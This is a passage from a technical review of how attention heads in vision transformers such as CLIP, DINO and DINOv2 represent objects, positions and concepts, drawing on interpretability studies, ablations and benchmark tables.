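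Around the middle of the network, the overlap drops in CLIP and the label-trained network but not in the others. In those two networks, both class and patch tokens begin to attend strongly to a few patches at seemingly arbitrary positions. Walmer and colleagues call these sparse repeating patterns because the same positions receive strong attention across many heads and layers, though the positions change from image to image. In layers 1 to 3 of DINO, some heads produce slightly similar, grid-like maps, but these vary between heads and may just sample the image at intervals.

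CLIP still retains some information about where objects are. In the final layer, averaging the maps of all its patch tokens, instead of using the class token's map, sharply increases the overlap. The DAVIS video test and a test of matching points between photographs show that the patch tokens also hold a good deal of local information in the middle of the network. The table gives the best score for each network, with the layer that produced it in brackets.

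| Training | Video outlines | Matched points (%) | Nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 60 (12) | 28.3 (9) | 76.1 (12) |
| MoCo-v3 | 61 (11) | 25.9 (9) | 71.6 (12) |
| CLIP | 60 (9) | 30.7 (8) | 75.8 (12) |
| Category labels | 59 (8) | 28.6 (9) | 83.8 (12) |
| MAE | 54 (12) | 22.7 (11) | 45.2 (12) |
| BEiT | 58 (9) | 24.1 (8) | 26.8 (8) |

CLIP equals DINO on the videos and beats it at matching points, but only with patch tokens from layer 8 or 9. On the videos, CLIP and the label-trained network get worse in later layers, while DINO performs best in its last layer. Comparing only the final layers of DINO and CLIP therefore exaggerates how differently they represent objects.

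Walmer and colleagues suggest that the later layers of CLIP and of networks trained with labels have finished processing the scene's layout and mainly compute the final output. The class token does improve in these layers, regardless of how its attention maps look.

### Are the scattered patches high-norm tokens?

This is probably true, but it is an inference. Walmer and colleagues did not measure token norms, and they did their study before Darcet and colleagues described high-norm tokens.

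At size Base, Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP and label-trained DeiT-III but not in DINO, and the scattered attention patterns show the same split. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, Jiang and colleagues saw the norms jump in the seventh of 12 layers, just before the class token began to attend strongly to single patches. A few tokens that attract every head would also explain why the bright positions vary between images but hardly at all between heads.

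Jiang and colleagues came closer to testing this with their test-time register, which moved OpenCLIP's high-norm tokens out of the image. The last layer's average attention map then fitted objects better than before, and slightly better than DINOv2's did after the same edit. This suggests that CLIP's late heads pick out objects to some extent, and that the high-norm tokens partly obscure this. But Jiang and colleagues used OpenCLIP, while Walmer and colleagues used OpenAI's original network, so the bright patches in the two networks may not behave identically.

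The late attention maps of CLIP ViT-B/32 mostly show a blob in the centre, much like DINO's, and fit objects far better than those of CLIP ViT-B/16. Walmer and colleagues wonder whether the patterns are a sign of overfitting, because they are weaker in networks with such large patches. Another possible reason for the weaker patterns is that high-norm tokens tend to replace patches that look like their neighbours, and an image cut into only 49 large patches may have fewer of those. Measuring token norms at the bright positions in both networks would be a simple test of this explanation.

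### Position and content in DINOv2's heads

An attention map shows that one patch attends to another, but not why. It might do so because both show fur, or because one is directly above the other. In *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), researchers at Harvard separate these causes in two steps.

They begin by splitting each patch token into three parts. For the token at position $p$ in image $x$,

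$$z_p(x) = \mu + \mu_p + c_p(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all images and positions. The position part $\mu_p$ is the average over images at position $p$, minus $\mu$. The content part $c_p(x)$ is the remainder. Suppose one entry of the token is 5 on the left and 1 on the right in the first image, and 7 on the left and 3 on the right in the second. The overall average is 4 and the left-hand average is 6, so the position part on the left is +2. The content part on the left of the second image is +1, because 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

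In the next step they look at how a head compares two tokens. Its score for token $i$ reading from token $j$ depends on the query and key matrices only through their product $W = W_Q W_K^{\top}$. A singular value decomposition breaks this product into separate channels, or modes:

$$z_i^{\top} W z_j = \sum_{m=1}^{64} \sigma_m\, (z_i^{\top} u_m)\,(v_m^{\top} z_j)$$

Each mode $m$ has a direction $u_m$ for the reading token, a direction $v_m$ for the token it reads from, and a strength $\sigma_m$. A mode contributes to the score only if both tokens match their directions. If $u_m$ matches eye tokens and $v_m$ matches head tokens, the mode links parts of an animal. If $u_m$ matches tokens in the top row of the image and $v_m$ matches sky tokens, the mode links a position to a type of content.

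Putting the three parts of each token into this sum gives nine combinations, or six if the direction of reading doesn't matter. The researchers measured the energy of each combination, meaning the squared size of its contribution. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and two networks, DINOv2 ViT-B/14 with registers and a label-trained ViT-B/16. Each network has 12 layers of 12 heads with 64 modes each, or 9,216 modes in total. They did not test CLIP.

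The two networks compare as follows:

| | DINOv2 Base with registers | Label-trained Base |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share of energy | Combinations involving content | Combinations involving content |
| Energy linking content to position | Higher in every layer | Lower |
| Spread of energy over modes | Over many | Concentrated in a few |
| Position readable by a linear probe | Nearly always in early layers, about 20% in the deepest | The same at both ends, but falls sooner |
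| Shape of the position parts | A flat sheet like the image grid, in all layers | Close to a single line by layer 5 |

Both networks thus attend mainly by content, but DINOv2 retains more information about position. The difference is largest in the middle layers. For the last row, the researchers reduced the position parts to three dimensions and plotted them. In DINOv2, patches that are neighbours in the image stay neighbours in the plot. In the label-trained network, the rows and columns of the grid become hard to tell apart.

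Most modes specialize in position, content or the overall average. On a triangular plot with a corner for each, they cluster near the corners instead of filling the middle, slightly more so in DINOv2. The researchers report that whole heads also fall into groups, exchanging mainly content, mainly position, or a mixture. Because both networks show this pattern, they take it to be a general property of multi-head attention. In their appendix, they are more cautious about heads. One head can contain modes of different types, so they attribute the finer specialization to individual modes.

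Before plotting, the researchers scale the energy of each combination to a total of 1 within each head. A mode close to the position corner therefore carries a large share of that head's positional exchange, but the head's positional exchange may be small next to its content exchange. Energy also doesn't exactly measure influence, because whatever a score draws from the average part of the token being read is the same for every patch, and the softmax cancels it.

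A linear probe could not recover position from the content part, but this is only weak evidence that the split between position and content worked. Subtracting the position part gives every position the same average, so a linear probe would almost certainly fail. A nonlinear probe might still detect position.

The researchers use these results to explain why DINOv2 recognises whole shapes better than label-trained networks. Keeping a map of positions while enriching the content of each token would plausibly help. They did not damage the position parts to see whether shape recognition suffers, so the link remains a correlation. The comparison also does not show which part of DINOv2's training is responsible. The masked-patch loss is a good candidate, because a hidden patch starts with only its position and has to gather content from elsewhere. But the released Base network was trained without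 masking, by copying the giant DINOv2 network, so if masking is the cause, the Base network must have acquired the behaviour through copying.

CLIP may be closer to the label-trained network here. Baxevanakis and colleagues found far less information about exact position in the patch tokens of OpenCLIP Base than in those of DINOv2 giant, but the two networks differ greatly in size, and the probes used only the output.

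### Within objects, then between them

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2, on two tasks that involve comparing simple coloured shapes. In the easier task, the network has to decide whether two objects have the same shape and colour. In the harder task, which children under six struggle with, the network has to judge whether each of two pairs is "same" or "different", and then whether the two judgments agree.

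The networks trained on 6,400 images of objects drawn from 16 shapes and 16 colours. Each object filled a known set of patches, exactly four in networks with 16-pixel patches, so the researchers could follow attention from object to object. For every head, they computed the share of attention that an object's patches send outside the object, leaving out the class token. They took the higher of the objects' shares in each image and averaged it over 1,000 images. Heads that score near 0 attend mostly within objects, and heads that score near 1 attend mostly outside them. This score defines "local" by the objects, whereas attention distance defines it by how far apart the patches are.

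In CLIP ViT-B/16, the order of processing is clear:

| Attention from an object's patches | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| To the same object | Peaks in layer 3 | Peaks in layer 3 |
| To the other object in the pair | Peaks in layer 6 | Peaks in layer 5 |
| To the other pair | – | Peaks after that |
| To the background | Nearly all attention after layer 6 | Last to peak |

CLIP evidently processes each object before comparing objects. In the harder task, it compares the objects within each pair before comparing the pairs, as a person probably would. Lepori and colleagues found the same two stages in DINOv2 and in networks trained on ImageNet labels. CLIP and DINOv2 were each at least 97% correct on new images in both tasks.

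Attention to another object doesn't prove that the network is comparing anything, so the researchers also changed the tokens directly. In CLIP and DINOv2, they found one set of directions that carries an object's colour and another that carries its shape. Suppose an image shows two identical shapes in different colours. Replacing one object's colour information with that of a matching object from another image should change the answer from "different" to "same". In CLIP's early layers, this worked for either property without disturbing the other. The network could also compare some artificial colours and shapes made by adding real ones together, but not random vectors.

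DINO did not show the sequence on the harder task. A network that started from random weights did not show it on the easier task and had almost no heads that worked within objects. Pretraining therefore matters, but it does not require captions. DINO and DINOv2 differ in their data and in the masked-patch loss, and either difference might explain DINO's failure.

All these networks had been fine-tuned on the task for 200 rounds, so the stages may be something that CLIP and DINOv2 learn easily rather than something they do with every photograph. Still, the first stage agrees with the fall in attention distance that Walmer and colleagues saw in layers 3 to 6 without any fine-tuning. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the late move to the background occurs because the networks are storing object information in background patches that serve as registers, but attention scores alone cannot confirm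 this.

### Heads sorted with the help of eye tracking

Attention maps of single photographs left open whether DINO's heads divide up the scene between them. To investigate this, Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) compared heads with human gaze in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*. They trained 36 small networks on ImageNet-1k, half with DINO and half with labels. For each method, six networks had 4 layers, six had 8 and six had 12. All had six heads per layer and 16-pixel patches, and all were trained for 300 epochs. This controls for data and architecture much better than a comparison of published networks, though the image distortions used in training still differed between the two methods.

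The human data came from 104 people who watched a 77-second video made of 12 short clips showing people. For the networks, the researchers treated the brightest point of each head's class-token attention map as its gaze. They measured how far each head's gaze was from the typical human gaze throughout the video.

The best heads of the 12-layer DINO networks were about as close to it as individual adults without autism were, and the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.10$). Every other group of networks was further away, and label-trained networks were further away than DINO networks of the same depth. The comparison used only the top five heads from each network, so it shows that some DINO heads are human-like but not that DINO's attention as a whole is. In a second set of 200 clips, the match held for films with human actors but was weaker for cartoons and weakest for nature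 films.

The most human-like heads were usually not in the last layer. Yamamoto and colleagues took all 144 heads from layers 7 and 8 of the 8-layer DINO networks and layers 9 and 10 of the 12-layer ones, and grouped them by the similarity of their maps. A vote among 24 statistical criteria favoured three groups:

| Group | Heads | Share (%) | Main target of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 24 | 17 | Faces, especially that of the main character |
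| G2 | 92 | 64 | Whole figures, with sharp outlines |
| G3 | 28 | 19 | Background |

The 144 heads belong to 12 networks, so each network has on average two face heads in the layers examined. The face heads' attention fell on human faces about 92% of the time, compared with 65% for the adults' gaze. It fell on the eyes about as often as the adults' gaze did (42% and 43%) but on the mouth far more often (32% and 12%). It also tended to fall on the faces of animals, including elephants and goldfish.

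Besides faces, G1 heads picked out the one item in artificial displays that differed from the rest in colour, size, shape or orientation. They seem to mark whatever stands out most, which in a film is usually a face. When two boys talked, the viewers' gaze moved back and forth between them, but the G1 heads stayed mostly on the boy whose face was larger. The networks processed each frame separately and could not detect who was speaking.

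This is better evidence that heads specialise than Caron and colleagues' coloured overlays, because the same groups appear across many frames and separately trained networks. However, Yamamoto and colleagues did not group the label-trained heads or test CLIP, so their work does not show whether CLIP has face heads of this kind.

In another comparison with human gaze, *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) notes that DINO's heads can highlight several separate regions at once. UNISAL, a model trained on records of where people look, produces smoother maps with a single peak.

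### How alike the heads are

Nozawa and colleagues find that the attention heads of DINOv2 are often too similar. In a photograph of doughnuts in front of a box, for example, every last-layer head attended at least partly to the box.

They also measured the entropy of the attention maps, which is 1 when attention covers the image evenly and lower when it is concentrated. If all heads have the same map, averaging them changes nothing. If they attend to different places, the average map is more spread out than the separate ones. The increase in entropy therefore shows how much the heads differ:

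$$H\Big(\frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=1}^{h} a_k\Big) - \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=1}^{h} H(a_k)$$

where $a_k$ is the map of head $k$ and $h$ is the number of heads. For a ViT-L/16 with registers that they trained with the ordinary DINOv2 method, the entropy was 0.884 for single heads and 0.927 for the average map, a difference of only 0.04. When they added their two losses that push heads towards different regions, the figures were 0.749 and 0.917, a difference of 0.17. The ordinary heads are broad as well as similar, since each one alone covers most of the image to some degree.

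Even so, DINOv2's attention maps fit objects better than CLIP's. Nozawa and colleagues averaged the last-layer heads of four published Large networks and scored the resulting maps, again keeping every patch with more than the average weight. The table shows the overlap with the true outlines and the average precision, which depends on how the weights rank the patches, so it needs no cut-off.

| Network | Overlap, ImageNet | Overlap, VOC12 | Average precision, VOC12 |
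|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III (labels) | 38.2 | 38.0 | 77.5 |
| CLIP | 47.1 | 45.4 | 77.7 |
| DINOv2 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 83.9 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 53.7 | 55.5 | 84.0 |

DINOv2 leads CLIP on VOC12 by about 7 points in overlap and 6 in average precision. Registers add almost 3 points of overlap but hardly change average precision, which makes sense if they mainly remove a few patches with very high attention weights here. Such patches raise the average weight, so parts of the object fall below the cut-off, but they barely change the ranking of the other patches. DeiT-III and CLIP are also much closer in average precision than in overlap.

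Nozawa and colleagues attribute the stray bright patches in the maps of DeiT-III, CLIP and plain DINOv2 to high-norm tokens. They inferred this from the maps, as others have done, without measuring the norms. In their example images, stray patches dominate the maps of DeiT-III and CLIP, while the DINOv2 map has only one and otherwise shows a usable outline. The scores can be compared only with each other, because Jiang and colleagues got a much lower overlap for DINOv2 Large on the same ImageNet images.

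The similarity of DINOv2's heads is largely compatible with the three groups in DINO. Yamamoto and colleagues studied small networks. In the 12-layer ones, they looked two or more layers before the end, where attention was most human-like, and even there almost two thirds of the heads marked whole figures. In a last layer where most heads mark the main object, the heads would look much alike. Nozawa and colleagues accept that ordinary DINOv2 heads specialize by content and capture different features of an image, which two heads can do while attending to exactly the same patches.

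## CLIP heads labelled with text

In CLIP, researchers can compare a head's output with text to learn what information the head passes on, which attention maps do not show. Gandelsman and colleagues did this for OpenCLIP and found late heads whose output varies mainly with colour, shape, the number of objects or the place where a photograph was taken.

Removing the location heads made the network rely less on backgrounds, so some of these labels describe what the heads contribute. But in ViT-L/14, between 10 and 28 of the 64 late heads have no clear role, depending on how one judges them.

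### The image representation as a sum

A learned matrix $P$ maps CLIP's final class token into the shared image-text space. Because that token is a running sum, the image representation $M(I)$ is also a sum:

$$M(I) = P z^0 + \sum_{l} P a^{l} + \sum_{l} P f^{l}$$

Here $z^0$ is the starting value of the class token, and $a^l$ and $f^l$ are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $l$ add to it. The attention terms split further, by head and by the token that each head reads. Through head $h$ of layer $l$, token $i$ contributes

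$$c_{i,l,h} = P\, \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

where $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the class token's attention weight and $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the head's own matrix. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of 16 heads and reads 257 tokens, which makes 98,688 such vectors for every image. Adding them up over tokens gives the direct contribution of one head. Adding them up over layers and heads gives the contribution of one position in the image.

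Each of these vectors has 768 entries and lies in the same space as the caption vectors. The dot product of the image representation with a caption vector $t$ splits in the same way as the representation itself, so $c_{i,l,h} \cdot t$ is exactly how much one term adds to the caption's score. CLIP's cosine similarity also divides by the length of the image vector, but this length is the same for every caption, so it doesn't change their order.

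The final layer normalization rescales the class token by an amount that depends on the whole token, which slightly complicates the sum. Gandelsman and colleagues record that amount for each image and treat it as a fixed number, so the sum stays exact.

Training compares only the complete sum with captions, so a single term need not have a meaning that text can express. Experiments have to test whether it does.

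### Which layers contribute directly

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation to find which terms matter. They replaced the direct contributions of all feed-forward layers with their averages over the ImageNet validation set and measured zero-shot accuracy on the same images. In a separate test, they replaced the contribution from the class token's attention to itself with its average.

| OpenCLIP network | Unchanged (%) | Feed-forward layers averaged (%) | Class token's reading from itself averaged (%) |
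|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 69.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 74.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | 78.0 | 76.3 | 76.9 |

Ablating the feed-forward layers lowers accuracy by 1 to 3 points, and ablating the class token's attention to itself lowers it by about 1, so most of the direct effect must come from what attention heads read from patches. When the researchers averaged out the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first, accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four, then fell steeply. In ViT-L/14, those are layers 20 to 23, counted from 0, with 64 heads in total.

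The earlier layers and the feed-forward parts are still necessary, because they produce the tokens that the late heads take as input. Mean ablation of a direct contribution leaves those tokens unchanged. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment on register neurons, setting ten feed-forward neurons of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to zero lowered accuracy by almost 16 points. Mean ablation of the direct contributions of every feed-forward layer in that network lowers accuracy by only 3 points.

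### How TextSpan labels a head

TextSpan is an algorithm that looks for a short list of sentences that together account for most of the variation in a head's output. If $c_1, \dots, c_K$ are the head's contributions for $K$ images and $\bar c$ is their average, a set of sentences $\mathcal{T}$ explains the variance

$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\lVert \text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - \bar c) \big\rVert^2$$

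where $\text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the directions of those sentences. Principal component analysis solves a similar problem exactly, but it can choose any direction. TextSpan has to choose from a list, so it picks one sentence at a time:

1. Encode every candidate sentence with CLIP's text network, and keep only the part of its vector that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
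2. Compute the dot product of each sentence with the head's output for every image.
3. Choose the sentence whose dot products vary most from image to image.
4. Remove that sentence's direction from all the head outputs and from all the sentences.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list is long enough.

As an example in two dimensions, suppose a head's outputs for four images are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is zero and their total variance is 2.5. The two candidate sentences, A and B, have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

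The dot products with A are 2, −2, 0 and 0, which have a variance of (4 + 4)/4 = 2.0. Those with B are 1.2, −1.2, 0.8 and −0.8, with a variance of 1.04. TextSpan chooses A because its variance is larger. It then removes A's direction from the outputs, which become (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and from B, which becomes (0, 0.8). B now points along the only direction left, so it accounts for the remaining variance of 0.5.

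The second label is less accurate than the first. B's vector points partly in A's direction, but only the part perpendicular to A describes what remains of the head's output. In a real list, a later sentence may likewise mention things that have little to do with why TextSpan chose it.

Gandelsman and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate the 3,498 candidate sentences. They first asked for general descriptions of images and then, after seeing some patterns in the results, for more sentences of the same kinds, such as ones about colours and letters. The added sentences make a colour head easier to recognise, but they also weight the list towards properties the researchers had already noticed.

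One test of whether the sentences capture what matters was to keep only the part of each of the 64 late heads' output that lies along the directions of that head's own 60 sentences, and to replace the rest with its average. ViT-L/14 still classified 72.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.3% before the change.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a head in this network computes only 64 numbers per token before its last matrix. Its contribution can therefore vary in only about 64 directions, and 60 sentences cover nearly all of them. ChatGPT's sentences also preserved accuracy better than common English words or random vectors did at every list length from 10 to 60, which is stronger evidence. A pool of 28,767 sentences written for the ImageNet categories did even better with short lists, but not with 60 sentences per head.

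### The named heads

For some heads, the first few sentences all concern one property. These are the examples that Gandelsman and colleagues selected from ViT-L/14:

| Role | Layer and head | Among the first five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 22, 11 | Charcoal grey, sepia, red |
| Textures | 23, 12 | Pointillism, woven baskets, quilted fabric |
| Shapes | 22, 1 | Semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval |
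| Locations | 22, 2 | City park, home interior, underground station |
| Geo-locations | 21, 11 | Arizona desert, Rio de Janeiro, Seoul |
| Counting | 23, 10 | Six subjects, four people, the number 10 |
| Letters | 22, 8 | The letters V, F and D |
| Animals | 22, 6 | Birds, dogs, a dragonfly |
| Objects | 22, 3 | Jacket, helmet, table |

The position of the texture head is uncertain because the appendix lists the same five texture descriptions under head 0 of layer 22. One of the two entries is presumably a mistake.

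Several heads in the full list of 64 have the same role. At least five in layers 21 and 22 deal mainly with colour. One is labelled mostly with blue, purple, pink and orange, another with yellow, orange and green, and others with greys, silver or black and white. Head 7 of layer 22 seems to track the seasons, and head 4 of layer 20 the number of people.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also reports heads that read letters in CLIP's late layers, and notes the same finding in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024). The 2024 paper relates how heads specialize to the main directions in which their outputs vary.

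### Heads without a clear role

Many heads have text descriptions with no common theme. The first five for head 3 in layer 21 include a timekeeping mechanism, lakes in Canada, a sports challenge and the Namib Desert. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that not every head captures a single property but do not count the exceptions.

In two later studies, ChatGPT labelled each head based on its first five TextSpan descriptions, and judges decided how many of the five fitted the label. Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) judged the descriptions by hand in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, which Gandelsman co-wrote. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) used three language models as judges and counted a description as fitting only if all three agreed. The table converts the published shares into numbers of heads.

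| Network | Late heads | At least three descriptions fit, judged by hand | At least three fit, judged by language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 64 | 36 | 54 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 64 | 29 | 42 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 48 | 17 | 38 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 48 | 8 | 37 |

The first row shows the network that Gandelsman and colleagues labelled. It has 28 heads without a clear role by the first count and 10 by the second. The two counts differ even more for the LAION-trained Base network, where heads with a clear role are rare by one count and common by the other. This difference matters for comparisons with DINO because DINO exists only at sizes Small and Base.

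The language models may not be the cause of the difference. One of the researchers in the 2025 study checked 100 descriptions from each of three networks, and the human and machine judgements agreed well (kappa above 0.8). But some of the labels are so vague that almost anything fits them. In the LAION-trained Large network, all five descriptions were judged to fit the label for 21 of the 64 heads, but four of those heads are labelled "Descriptions", "Descriptive" or "Visual". For one of the four, Gandelsman and colleagues list an ornate cathedral, a close-up of a reptile, a seagull, a clover and space exploration. Without these four, 17 heads have a specific label that fits every description.

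Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three reasons a head may lack a clear role: it may not correspond to any coherent property, the pool may have no sentence for its property, or it may work together with other heads and make sense only as part of that group.

### Removing the location heads

If a head's label is right, removing the head should remove the information the label describes. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. It has four groups, since waterbirds and landbirds each appear on both water and land. A classifier that relies on the background does badly on the two groups where bird and background don't match, so the usual score is accuracy in the worst group.

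The researchers read the TextSpan descriptions, marked every head that dealt with locations or geo-locations, and replaced those heads' direct contributions with their averages. As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result.

| OpenCLIP network | Worst group, unchanged (%) | Location heads removed (%) | Random heads removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
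| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

In ViT-L/14, removing the heads raises accuracy over the whole dataset from 73.1% to 84.2%. The worst group, landbirds on water, gains most (47.7% to 72.9%), followed by waterbirds on land (66.2% to 77.8%). Accuracy for birds on matching backgrounds changes by at most 1 point. This is what one would expect if the removed heads carried information about the background and little about the bird.

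Removing heads at random also improved ViT-L/14 by 10 points in the best of five attempts. The expected gain from random removal is smaller, but some of the 25-point gain may not depend on the labels.

ViT-H/14 improves much less in its worst group, waterbirds on land. Its accuracy rises from 71.0% to 87.9% for landbirds on water but falls from 69.8% to 62.3% for waterbirds on water. The network seems biased towards classifying birds as landbirds whatever the background, and removing background information would not correct that.

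In the 2025 study, Madasu and colleagues disabled heads by setting their attention weights to zero, so this test includes the heads' effects through later layers. Disabling the location heads of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lowered its accuracy at recognising the country where a photograph was taken from 22.8% to 14.1%. Disabling heads labelled with unrelated concepts, such as animals, had little effect on that task.

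Not every label predicts such a specific loss. Disabling the object heads of ViT-L/14 lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of ten broad categories, only from 92.1% to 91.3%. Other heads may hold the same information about objects and make up for the loss. The evidence is strongest for location heads, because removing them reduces the influence of the background in one test and impairs the recognition of places in the other.

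### Finding images by one property

The heads can also be used to compare images by a single property. Gandelsman and colleagues search for images where one head's contribution is similar to its contribution for a given image, measuring similarity by dot product. For one photograph, a colour head retrieved pictures of black-and-white objects, while a counting head retrieved pictures with two objects.

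Madasu and colleagues combined all the heads with the same label. In a CLIP ViT-B/32, the colour heads matched a photograph of a tiger with other images containing orange, black and green.

These are selected examples without a score. For a less selective check, Gandelsman and colleagues chose three late heads at random and retrieved the images that best matched each head's first ten descriptions. The images fitted the descriptions in most cases. But a head could retrieve black-and-white images for a matching description and still respond to other things, so this check supports the labels less strongly than the removal tests do.

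### Finding objects by decomposition

Adding up the contributions by position instead of by head gives a map of how much each patch adds to a caption's score. For a text $t$, the value at position $i$ is $c_i \cdot t$, where $c_i$ is everything the class token received from that position. Gandelsman and colleagues computed this map for "An image of a [category]", subtracted the average map over all ImageNet categories, and counted the patches above a threshold as the object.

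They compared the result with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 4,276 ImageNet images:

| Method | Pixels correct (%) | Overlap | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 65.7 | 43.8 | 76.1 |
| GradCAM | 70.3 | 44.5 | 70.3 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 69.2 | 47.5 | 78.3 |
| Decomposition by position | 75.2 | 54.5 | 81.6 |

Two earlier techniques, GradCAM and the method of Chefer et al. (2021), highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output. The decomposition scores almost 11 points higher than raw attention on overlap, so CLIP holds more information about where objects are than its attention maps show.

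One reason for the gain is probably that the decomposition includes the vectors that the attention weights multiply, so the decomposition is less distorted by high-norm patches that are bright on an attention map but add little to the class token. Part of the gain also comes from using the category name, because the raw attention map is the same for every text and highlights a dog's owner even when the dog is the labelled object.

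Schaffer and colleagues' finding that CLIP's background patches score higher than its object patches does not contradict this, because the two methods examine different vectors. Their scores use the final patch tokens, which CLIP discards, so training does not push those tokens to match the text. The decomposition uses what each patch contributed to the output through the class token.

Splitting the sum by both head and position shows which patches contribute to a single description. For a photograph that includes the Eiffel Tower, the strongest description in head 13 of layer 22, labelled geo-location, was "a photo taken in Paris", and the patches that contributed to it were those showing the tower. This supports the label in a way that a list of sentences cannot, though again only in selected images.

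### What a label leaves open

The labels cover only direct contributions. A head in layer 10 may detect edges or textures that every late head relies on, but this method would miss it because its direct contribution is small. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, traces how single feed-forward neurons affect the output through later attention heads. It finds that the direct contributions of the feed-forward layers are nearly constant across images, which explains why averaging them has so little effect.

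The candidate sentences also limit the labels. TextSpan always returns a sentence, even if none of its 3,498 candidates fits well. If a head tracked how blurred a picture is and no candidate described blur, TextSpan would label the head with the nearest substitutes, and the head might look as if it had no role.

A label also describes how a head's output varies over a particular set of images, which is different from the head's function. The output could vary a lot with colour without affecting the predicted category. The variation also depends on the images, so the animal head's output would vary much less over a collection of only dog images. Establishing a head's function requires removing the head and testing for a specific loss of ability. Gandelsman and colleagues did this for locations but not for counting, shapes, textures or letters.

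All these methods rely on CLIP's own text network to label the heads. DINO and DINOv2 have no such network, so labelling their heads this way requires an extra step that maps their outputs into CLIP's space.

### Several concepts within one head

A label such as "colours" doesn't say how a head represents green or red. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, look inside single heads by analysing their weights instead of their outputs. They split the matrix that determines what a head passes on with a singular value decomposition, the same tool that separated the modes of DINOv2's query and key matrices. The head's output for a token $z$ becomes

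$$W_{VO}\, z = \sum_{j=1}^{64} \sigma_j\, (u_j \cdot z)\, v_j$$

The head can detect each direction $u_j$ in a token, and it then adds $v_j$ to the class token with strength $\sigma_j$. The 64 late heads of OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 have 4,096 such $(u_j, v_j)$ pairs in total.

To name a direction $v_j$, the researchers map it into CLIP's shared space and rebuild it from a few concepts. The concepts come from ConceptNet, a knowledge base with 1.35 million entries. Simply taking the closest concept could reduce a direction for a red apple to either "red" or "apple", so their algorithm, COMP, combines several concepts with positive weights. At each step it prefers a concept that both matches the part still unexplained and resembles the concepts already chosen:

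$$\text{score}(g) = r \cdot g + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } (g \cdot g') \text{ over the chosen concepts } g'$$

This is a simplified form. Here $r$ is the unexplained part, $g$ is the candidate's text vector, and $\lambda$ sets how much coherence counts. With $\lambda = 0$, the algorithm rebuilds the direction more accurately but tends to choose unrelated concepts.

The examples agree well with the earlier labels for the same heads:

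| Layer and head | Concepts for one direction, from the weights | Role suggested by TextSpan |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 4 | Two girls, two combatants, comedy duos | Number of people |
| 21, 11 | Ocean beach, surf culture, San Diego | Geo-locations |
| 22, 7 | Late December, winter clothes, bare trees | Seasons |
| 23, 8 | Pink red, scarlet, red background | Colours |

The researchers selected these examples, and both methods depend on CLIP's text network. Still, the agreement is good evidence that the roles are not just products of ImageNet or of ChatGPT's sentences, because the two methods use different vocabularies and the weights do not depend on the input images. According to its supplement, *From Weights to Concepts* uses images only to compute one average vector, which corrects for a general offset between images and texts in CLIP's space.

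The table also shows more specific roles. The seasons head has a direction for winter, and the head that tracks the number of people has one for pairs of any kind, including pairs of credit cards. A head's role may therefore be a family of related directions, which TextSpan summarises in text.

Gentile and colleagues also retrieved the images from a large web collection that best matched each direction. A language model that accepts images then rated how well the concepts fitted these images, and rated them higher than TextSpan's descriptions of whole heads. Even 50 concepts did not rebuild every direction perfectly, so some directions probably contain things that words do not describe well. Replacing all the directions in the last layer with their rebuilt versions hardly changed zero-shot accuracy.

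For Waterbirds, a language model rated how strongly each direction's concepts related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set the relevant $\sigma_j$ to zero. This removes only parts of heads.

| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | All groups (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random directions set to zero | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Location heads set to zero | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background directions set to zero | 82.7 | 70.6 |

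Removing single directions works slightly better than setting whole heads to zero, but worse than replacing whole heads with their averages, which Gandelsman and colleagues had used to reach 72.9% in the worst group. Single directions describe heads in more detail, but removing them has no clear advantage at this task. Strengthening the directions relevant to a classification task and weakening the others also brought only small gains, at most 1 point on flowers, aircraft and textures.

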